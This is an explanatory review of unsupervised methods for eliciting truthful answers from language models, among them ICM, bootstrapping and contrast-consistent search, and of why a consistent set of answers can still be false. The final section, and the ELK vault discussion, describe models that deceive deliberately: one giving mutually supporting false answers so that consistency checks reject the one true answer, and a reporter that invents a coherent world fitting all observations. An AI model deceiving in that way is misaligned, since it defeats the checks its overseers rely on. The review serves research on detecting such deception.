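Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of results so close to those from training on real labels. They repeated the experiment using a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them independently replicated the findings with different code on another base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

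Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily picks up without being told which feature matters.

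They also ran three ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a method:

- **Random errors.** They took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. Prompts with ICM's labels worked substantially better. Their explanation is that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.
- **Bad starting labels.** When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later rounds can correct early labels.
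- **No constraints.** Removing the constraints did little harm on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search almost always ended with the same label on every item.

The first result also suggests that ICM's errors are not random. If the errors fit the model's understanding of the task, checking them against the other labels is unlikely to reveal them.

### Training an assistant on the labels

ICM requires every labelled item to fit in one prompt, which is impractical when each item is a long conversation. For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). They split the items into several groups, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the labels of all groups but one, and had it relabel the remaining group. Within each set of linked items, they kept the label the model was most confident in and changed the others to agree with it.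 They repeated this for every group over several rounds.

The labels were then used to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies so that reinforcement learning can train the assistant to earn higher scores. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 unlabelled pairs of replies, the reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench, a standard test of such models. That was 6% better than a reward model trained on 512 pairs with high-quality human labels. However, human labels did better on average when there were 5,000 human-labelled pairs. For the older and weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead even with that many human labels.

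Wen and colleagues trained two assistants for 250,000 episodes each, one with the ICM reward model and one with a reward model trained on human labels. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored their replies. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. In the 2025 version of the experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained on ICM's labels won 60% of direct comparisons. A model judged the replies in both versions, so these results are weaker evidence of the assistants' quality than a comparison by people or against known answers would be.

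### Simple methods that come close

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of ICM were responsible for its results in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They used the same four datasets to test methods that take less compute and leave out the search for mutual predictability.

They report how much each method closes the gap between a model's score with no examples in its prompt and its score with many correctly labelled ones. For example, if those scores are 50% and 70%, a method that reaches 65% has closed 75% of the gap.

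| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first method puts two real items in the prompt and labels them at random. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model the task and the answer format. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the accuracy with correctly labelled examples.

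Bootstrapping means feeding a model's answers back to it as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues first had the model label some items with no examples. They then put eight of those labeled items, four "true" and four "false", into each new prompt and had the model label a second batch. They used 128 labeled items from that batch as examples in the final test. More rounds or more examples added at most one or two percentage points.

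The version with consistency also corrects the labels after each round. For each maths problem, the program accepts the solution with the highest confidence and any others with the same final answer, and rejects the rest. If no solution seems more likely right than wrong, it rejects them all. Fine-tuning on the model's unaided answers, corrected this way, almost matched fine-tuning on the answer key for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

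Using only the model's most confident answers as examples made less difference. It helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was hardly better than choosing examples at random.

Given these results, nearly matching the answer key on Alpaca in the original experiments is weak evidence that a method works, because an example with a random label does almost as well. GSM8K is a better test, because random labels reached only about 61% there, while correct ones reached about 68%.

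The blog task also looks easier than first reported. With no examples, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. With many correct examples, they measured about 78%, compared with 80%. This left elicitation a gap of about 3 points to close, rather than the original 15. Shrivastava and colleagues are unsure why their results differ, but suggest the form of the prompt may be part of the reason.

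### The answer key in the TruthfulQA rule

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of their work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA constraint as a rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be correct. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the experiments used a different rule, which came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if the key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise.

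Six proposed answers to one question allow 64 combinations of labels. The rule in the summary would leave seven, since at most one answer can be correct. The rule in the experiments leaves only two, the correct labels and their reverse, so a model that correctly judges just one of the six answers also labels the other five correctly.

Sometimes the model can label answers correctly without knowing anything about their subject. One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires them to share a label. They can't all be "true", because four different cities can't all be the biggest, so the model can label them all "false".

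This leak probably does not explain most of ICM's gain on TruthfulQA, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule. It may explain part of the 9-point lead over GPT-4o's labels, which were made without the rule, and part of the near tie with the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to compare results, so their TruthfulQA figures for methods that enforce consistency have the same problem. The rules for the other three tasks don't use the answer key.

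### Failed reruns and rising costs

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with the official code, using settings they had confirmed with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46%, slightly below chance, before the program had labelled all 256 items. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

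Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have given a good set of labels, but finding the peak required the answer key. Without one, the chemist with the new compound couldn't tell whether accuracy had just reached 75% or was already falling.

Another flaw in the original prompts was an extra space at the end. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so they often continue a prompt that ends in a space with a number. After "The capital of France is", a model predicted "Paris", but with a space added it began a sentence about the distance from Spain. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had examples with random labels.

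This flaw may make the comparison between ICM and the simple methods unfair to ICM. The simple methods used the corrected prompt, while the ICM figures came from the original experiments. Shrivastava and colleagues could not check this by running ICM with the corrected prompt, because their reruns failed.

ICM also takes a lot of computation. Each time it considers a label, it recalculates the probability of every label in the set. Labelling n items therefore takes at least n²/2 calculations, or about 33,000 for 256 items and 3.3 million for 2,560. The real number is higher because ICM considered each item two to four times on average, according to Wen and colleagues. Labelling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes, because its computation grows only in proportion to the number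 of items.

### Which part does the work

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. In their ablations, removing the constraints often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged and mainly made the results more variable. They suggest that mutual predictability enforces complicated, probabilistic relations that nobody could write down as rules.

Others who have worked with the method disagree. In an edited comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, the mentor of the follow-up project wrote that its results had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also replicating the work, found that consistency and the words in the prompt that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered much more.

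The two sides are partly talking about different things. Bootstrapping chooses each new label to fit labels already in the prompt, which tends to make the labels predictable from one another, even though it does not calculate mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are good evidence that ICM's compute-heavy search is unnecessary on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the labels don't need to agree with one another.

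Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, describe the connection mathematically. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log-probabilities of each answer given the answers before it. In an ideal model, where the order of the answers makes no difference, this sum is the log-probability of the whole set. ICM's measure instead conditions each answer on all the others. They prove that a simple form of bootstrapping approximately samples sets of answers according to their coherence, so bootstrapping and ICM have closely related aims.

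In their example, there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is divided equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food separately, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

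Changing the numbers shows how ICM's measure can go wrong. If only 2% of people use mayonnaise on both and the other four combinations have 24.5% each, mayonnaise on both is the least coherent of the five. It still has the highest mutual predictability, because anyone who uses mayonnaise on one food always uses it on the other, while someone who uses mustard on burgers has only an even chance of using ketchup on fries. Mutual predictability can therefore favour an improbable set of answers that support each other, much like the circular rules that Khot and colleagues had to ban. It is unclear how often this happens with real labels.

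Qiu and colleagues also prove that seeking coherence gives a guarantee about accuracy, which is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that produces the true answers. They stress that the guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the method is the best in practice. The proof also assumes some labelled examples, and they offer only a conjecture for coherence without labels for the task. If a model has absorbed a misconception from its training text, its probabilities are far from the truth on the questions where help is needed.

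An experiment could narrow the disagreement by running ICM and bootstrapping with the same corrected prompt and constraints, on tasks like GSM8K where correct labels help much more than random ones. If ICM did no better, there would be little reason to use its search. It would also be worth repeating the random-error ablation, in which the pattern of errors in the labels mattered a great deal. That result is hard to reconcile with the finding that random labels work about as well as correct ones on Alpaca. The number of examples may explain the difference, since Wen and colleagues used up to 160 in a prompt and Shrivastava and colleagues needed only one.

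### Moral judgments

The largest later application of ICM is to moral questions, where no undisputed answer key exists. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models judged 2,024 statements from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time for every model. Without ICM, the smaller Llama model was barely above chance and the larger one reached about 75%.

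Results on a second collection, ETHICS, varied by the kind of moral question:

| Kind of judgment | Model | Without ICM | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

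The gains were smallest on questions that require weighing one outcome against another. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of such reasoning. The result is also consistent with ICM bringing out common judgments that appear often in the model's training text.

The experiments did not test examples with random labels or bootstrapping, so they can't show how much of the improvement required ICM. The comparison with human labels is also uneven, because the models that learned from human labels had already been trained as assistants, while those that learned from ICM's labels were base models.

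Another test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". A model made an error if it failed to affirm a right for some group. The average error rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for assistants and 4.1% for ICM. ICM may have a built-in advantage on this test because it favours labels that are predictable from one another. The correct label for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, so ICM would tend to treat the groups alike even if it were no better at judging rights. Equal treatment is the goal here, but in a test where the correct answers differed between groups, the same tendency would hide those differences.

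Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model, using ICM's labels for 4,000 of about 199,000 items and labels from a first version of the model for the rest. It agreed with the crowdworkers 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the figure for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. The version of the study they presented at a 2026 conference leaves out this experiment.

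A smaller project, *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), combined ICM's labels with a training method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. It also reported better results than human supervision.

### Learning from self-generated labels

Elicitation adds no new knowledge, so a model can gain only so much from its own labels, and experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues point to such a limit. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size. They attribute the difference to a large set of correct labels teaching the model something new, as well as bringing out what it already knows. The advantage of 5,000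 human labels for Claude 4 Sonnet fits this explanation.

In some of the larger runs, accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. This happened when the model kept producing new labels as it trained, so its mistakes could feed back into later labels. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented this drop but did not produce the missing gain.

Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem without any fine-tuning. They had a small Llama assistant answer 100 maths problems repeatedly, with its current answers to other problems in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so much of the gain had usually disappeared by the end. As with the reruns of ICM, finding the best round requires the answer key. Accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from about 30% to about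 40%, so the improvement extended beyond the problems the model had practised on.

In early runs, the answers sometimes settled into a narrow pattern that was coherent but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from prompts that contained the original answers instead of the current ones. This limits how far the model's answers can move from the original ones, so it works best when the original answers are reasonably good.

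Wen and colleagues mention other work from 2025 that trains models, mostly Qwen models on maths and code, to become more certain of their own answers. They warn that Qwen results can mislead, since even random rewards improve those models' scores on some tests, probably because the test material was in their training data. Gains from using a model's own mutually consistent answers are therefore more convincing when they also appear in other model families, as ICM's do.

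All these experiments used training sets with roughly equal numbers of true and false items, a definite answer for every item, and no feature more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Bootstrapping, like the other methods they tested, lost accuracy when a more salient feature competed with the truth.

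They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and only the maths solutions extreme ones. Bootstrapping separated right from wrong solutions well, but it scored the opinions about as extremely as the maths. If the chemist included a question about the compound that the model had no basis for answering, the model would presumably label it as confidently as the rest, and that label would then serve as an example for labelling the others.

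## Why a consistent set of answers can be false

Joint inference makes answers more truthful only if consistency is evidence of truth. The argument that it is has five premises:

1. The true answers satisfy the constraints.
2. Few false sets of answers satisfy them too.
3. The model's answers reflect what it knows, and not what people believe or what someone wants to hear.
4. The model's mistakes are mostly unrelated, so they conflict with its correct answers more than they support each other.
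5. Truth is the feature of the statements that stands out most to the model. Methods that search for a pattern, such as ICM, need this premise in particular.

True answers do satisfy the constraints as long as the constraints are correct. The other four premises can fail even then.

### Many patterns satisfy the same constraints

As the first section showed, simple constraints can leave many consistent sets of answers, of which only one is entirely correct. Contrast-consistent search tries to find the correct one without using the model's stated answers, so it is a good test of what consistency can do alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to read a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. It has four steps:

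1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

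The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives a probability of p₊ to the "Yes" text and p₋ to the "No" text, training tries to minimize

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

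Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two possible answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy. This choice used one piece of information from the answer key.

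They argued that the method works because few other features of a model are likely to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. One such property is whether a question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" and "Are fish mammals?" both have 14, so a probe that answers "yes" when the number is even gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for each. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, although its second answer is wrong.

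A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For any set of questions, replacing both of the probe's probabilities for each question with 1 minus their value reverses its answers to those questions but leaves this loss unchanged.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can only detect patterns that the network represents simply, and the network is unlikely to represent the number of letters that way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice.

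In one experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods correctly identified whether reviews were positive or negative only 50% of the time, which is chance. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so these probes must have responded to the combination of word and answer, such as "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed".

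In a more realistic experiment, each prompt said that Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the prompt included earlier answers from Alice that were correct except when the topic was a company. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while still doing well on other topics. The other two unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answers.

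Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the correct answer was still there. Training T5 further to follow instructions made it more resistant, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

Consistency may not explain the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that takes the difference between each pair's activations and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method has no consistency term, but it was right 70.1% of the time, 1.1 points less than contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of the accuracy may therefore come from using paired texts.

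Joint inference usually uses more constraints than the one between a statement and its denial. Answers that depended on a random added word would break rules such as "every dog is an animal" once the questions covered both dogs and animals. Joint inference also starts from the model's answers, which favour some consistent sets over others. But a false account of the world can still satisfy every constraint, and people's beliefs supply many such accounts.

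### What people believe is also consistent

Training on human writing encourages a model to represent what people think, whether or not it is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which this causes trouble. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

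People train the reporter on cases they fully understand. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- The direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's internal state and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the picture somehow to forecast the video. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is on the pedestal, that the camera is working and that nobody has broken in. These three answers are consistent because they describe a possible world, the one a person would infer from the video.

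More constraints of the usual kind would not rule out the human simulator, since a careful person's conclusions satisfy them too. More examples labelled by people may not help either. If the people never make mistakes, both reporters match the labels, and if they do, the human simulator matches them better.

The chemist with the new compound could face a version of this problem if chemists have misclassified it. Papers may then repeat the wrong class, an explanation of how the compound works, and a prediction about the enzyme that follows from the class and the explanation. A model that reports the accepted view would get all three wrong without contradicting itself.

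According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has replied to this kind of objection that several features of a model may behave like truth, but there will be few of them. Someone could therefore list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. If there were eight candidates, for instance, three well-chosen yes-or-no facts could be enough to identify the right one. Questions that no person can answer might provide such a test, because a feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while one that tracks the model's own knowledge could give a more definite answer.

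Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of consistent sets of beliefs in a model would be short. A model can predict internet text more easily if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set is largely consistent, so it could be mistaken for the model's knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments with Alice don't settle the matter, because the probes may have tracked either Alice's beliefs or merely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched the one in the answer.

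The features that behave like truth have to be counted in particular models, and neither side has done this. The test with unanswerable questions can also fail to distinguish a feature that tracks knowledge from one that tracks human opinion. People are often confident in false beliefs, and on questions about those beliefs both features would be equally definite.

### Mistakes that support each other

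Even a model that always gives its best answer can give a set of answers that are consistent but false if its mistakes have a common source. Most of the evidence comes from voting, where researchers can directly measure how often wrong answers coincide.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Consensus is Not Verification* whether adding votes makes the chosen answer more likely to be true when nothing outside the models can check it. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models (4 to 235 billion parameters) at each of two levels of randomness. They used 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and 100 each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended.

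In the most ingenious of the five methods compared for combining the answers, called "surprisingly popular", respondents also predict how others will answer, and the option that gets more votes than predicted wins. In a standard example, 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is that 92% will. The answer "no" therefore wins, with 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method depends on a minority who know the answer and expect most others to get it wrong.

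The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the larger models:

| Questions | Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Votes weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-oss-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 25.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| BoolQ | Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
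| Future events | GPT-oss-120B | 49.3 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 50.4 |
| Future events | Qwen3-235B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |

No method was reliably better than a single answer, not even pooling 125 votes from all five models. But with so few questions, a difference of several points could be chance, so the results rule out large, dependable gains but not small ones.

Two of the question sets are also weaker evidence than they seem. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could already answer, which helps explain why these models score far below the 50% that guessing would give. On questions about future events, a single answer was no better than chance. If the models know nothing about a question, voting can't draw out the right answer, whether or not their errors are related.

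The figures for Com2Sense are hard to reconcile. GPT-oss-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote only 38.9%. For both figures to hold, the votes must have been fairly close on the questions the majority got wrong, yet changing the level of randomness reversed the majority in only 1.5% of cases on this set.

Direct measurements of the errors are more convincing. Across all four sets, more randomness changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so extra samples mostly favoured the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked at MATH, a set of mathematics problems with many possible wrong answers. When a model's most common answer was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of the model's wrong answers. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Errors varied more on problems from AIME, a harder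 competition, where the top wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of wrong answers.

Models can also agree for reasons other than shared facts and misconceptions. In a further test, the models had to choose A, B, C or D after each of 10,000 strings of random characters. No answer was correct, but some pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on errors that models share. Kim and colleagues found that when different models err, they often give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, checking one model's answers against another's will become less informative.

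These experiments compare answers to one question at a time, and mistakes on different questions may be inconsistent with each other. A model that gets a compound's melting point wrong may still classify the compound correctly. The risk of a consistent but false set of answers is greatest when one mistaken belief determines the answers to many questions. Nobody appears to have measured how often language models' mistakes on related questions are consistent with each other.

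### Coherence and probability in philosophy

Philosophers have asked a similar question about beliefs: does the fact that a person's beliefs fit together make them more likely to be true? A common illustration uses witnesses. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the right one 30% of the time, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine. The chance that the named suspect is guilty depends on how many witnesses name the same person:

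| | One witness | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses, each right 30% of the time | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| The others repeat what the first said | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Independent witnesses who only guess | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, agreement is strong evidence even though each witness is usually wrong. Agreement adds nothing if the witnesses copy each other or know nothing. Similarly, consistency among a language model's answers is strong evidence that they are true only if the individual answers are better than guesses and their errors are at least partly independent.

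Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, several witnesses said they saw a man called Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness said he saw Dunnit far away at the time. Adding the belief that Dunnit has an identical twin reconciles their accounts. But the larger set cannot be more probable than the original, because it is true only if all the original beliefs are true and the twin exists.

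A model can do the same when someone asks it to explain a contradiction. It might answer that a compound belongs to a class that blocks the enzyme, but that the compound itself does not block it. If it then adds that the compound has an unusual shape, the answers are consistent, but the explanation may be made up. Systems that generate their own supporting statements, as REFLEX does, need a way to check that the additions are plausible on their own.

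The argument has a limit, because a larger set is always at least as likely to contain an error, coherent or not. A fairer comparison is between sets of the same size with equally reliable sources. For such cases, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Erik Olsson in 2005, proved that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent. This doesn't rule out coherence as useful evidence in particular cases, such as the first row of the table.

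### When something stands out more than truth

The poem task showed that ICM fails when the wanted feature doesn't stand out to the model at all. Canavan and colleagues studied the more likely case, in which the model recognizes truth but something else stands out more.

The tests covered prompting methods, probes such as contrast-consistent search, and probes trained on easy questions with known answers. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, so the results apply to ICM only by analogy.

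The task was to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, with a distracting feature added. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution chosen at random had extra punctuation or used the past or future tense.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
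| A professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| A different tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did the most damage because agreement with someone is a more salient feature to the model. It's also the most realistic feature, since questions often come with someone's opinion attached. The chemist should therefore leave colleagues' views out of the prompts.

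The same problem occurred with features that were already in the data. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, every method gave labels that matched it. Most methods also labelled online comments by whether they were toxic, even when the prompt asked whether they were sexually explicit. Bootstrapping was the exception on the comments, but not on the political statements. Naming a concept in the prompt is therefore not enough to make a method find it.

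**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare failures can't balance the true and false statements without knowing which are which. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct maths solutions, contrast-consistent search did much worse than on balanced data, as they expected. To their surprise, it did at least as well as on balanced data when they used only incorrect solutions.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. The score was AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy labelled questions scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it did not use the unbalanced data.

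The previous section described how bootstrapping scored political opinions, which have no definite answer, about as extremely as maths solutions. The other methods had similar trouble. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. That share is 50% if a method treats maths and opinions alike, and close to 100% if it gives maths solutions extreme scores and every opinion a middling one. No method without labels for the task reached 60%.

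The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search partly learned to tell maths from politics, a consistent distinction but not the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a shorter summary of the work that bootstrapping came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such a consistent set could be mistaken for a finding about politics when it only reflects a leaning in the model.

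### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to overcome these problems in two ways. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would detect truth. The probes either pointed in random directions or followed the main directions of variation in the activations. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest of the group on more than half of the examples.

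The second was to add labelled data from an easy task, comparing the sizes of two numbers. They trained some probes on the easy labels and the consistency loss together, and also used the easy labels to decide how much to weight each probe in a group.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Only groups of probes based on the main directions of variation followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the political statements, and they did not have the same success on the online comments. None of the combinations fixed the overconfidence about political opinions.

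Each remedy has a weak point. If most of the probes respond to the same distracting feature, weighting them by agreement strengthens that feature's influence. Labels on easy questions can exclude features unrelated to correctness, but if people answer all of those questions correctly, the labels can't separate truth from human opinion, because the human simulator would match them too.

Canavan and colleagues also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). It groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features before the search for truth. The method did not noticeably improve accuracy when the prompt included the professor's answer.

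These experiments have limits. They used only Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and no fine-tuning. Mixing maths problems with political opinions is also artificial. On the other hand, the probes without labels had some help that a real user wouldn't have, because Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

### A model that lies consistently

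All the failures so far could happen in a model with no tendency to deceive. A model might also give false answers on purpose, for example because its training rewarded answers that pleased people. Joint inference could catch a careless lie. Suppose a model falsely answers, with a confidence of 0.9, that a compound is harmless, but truthfully gives two other answers, also at 0.9, that each imply the opposite. If the rules linking those two answers to the false one each have a weight of 2, the penalty in log-odds is 2.20 for rejecting the lie, 4 for breaking both rules, and 4.39 for rejecting both true answers, so the solver rejects the lie.

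If the model also lies about the related questions, joint inference can make the deception harder to see. Suppose the model gives four false answers that support each other, each with confidence 0.9, and one true answer with confidence 0.7 that conflicts with all of them. The penalty for rejecting the true answer is only 0.85, compared with 8 for breaking the four rules against those conflicts and 8.79 for rejecting the four false answers. The solver therefore rejects the true answer, the only one that could have exposed the lie. Anyone who suspects deception should check the raw answers for contradictions before solving for a consistent set.

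Asking each question in a separate conversation makes it harder for a model to keep its answers consistent, because it cannot see its earlier ones. But a model that consistently hides the same thing can still give the same false answer each time, just as a truthful model can repeat the same true one.

Consistency constraints make lying harder but don't rule it out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this in its review of 197 proposals for getting a reporter like the one in the vault to answer honestly. Under some of the proposals, a reporter could gain by making up answers to questions that people were unsure about. Requiring consistency prevents it from making up each answer separately, but it could still choose a possible world that fits everything people can observe, and answer every question as if that world were real. Some facts, such as what is happening on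 the far side of the moon, are so loosely connected to the rest that consistency hardly restricts the answers about them. According to the review, finding such a world may take a lot of computation, so the strategy might not always be practical.

In ICM, the same model supplies the labels and scores how well they fit together, so a deceptive model could give high probabilities to a false set. The risk is probably lower with a base model, which has not been rewarded in training for pleasing people, though it can still imitate deceptive writing.

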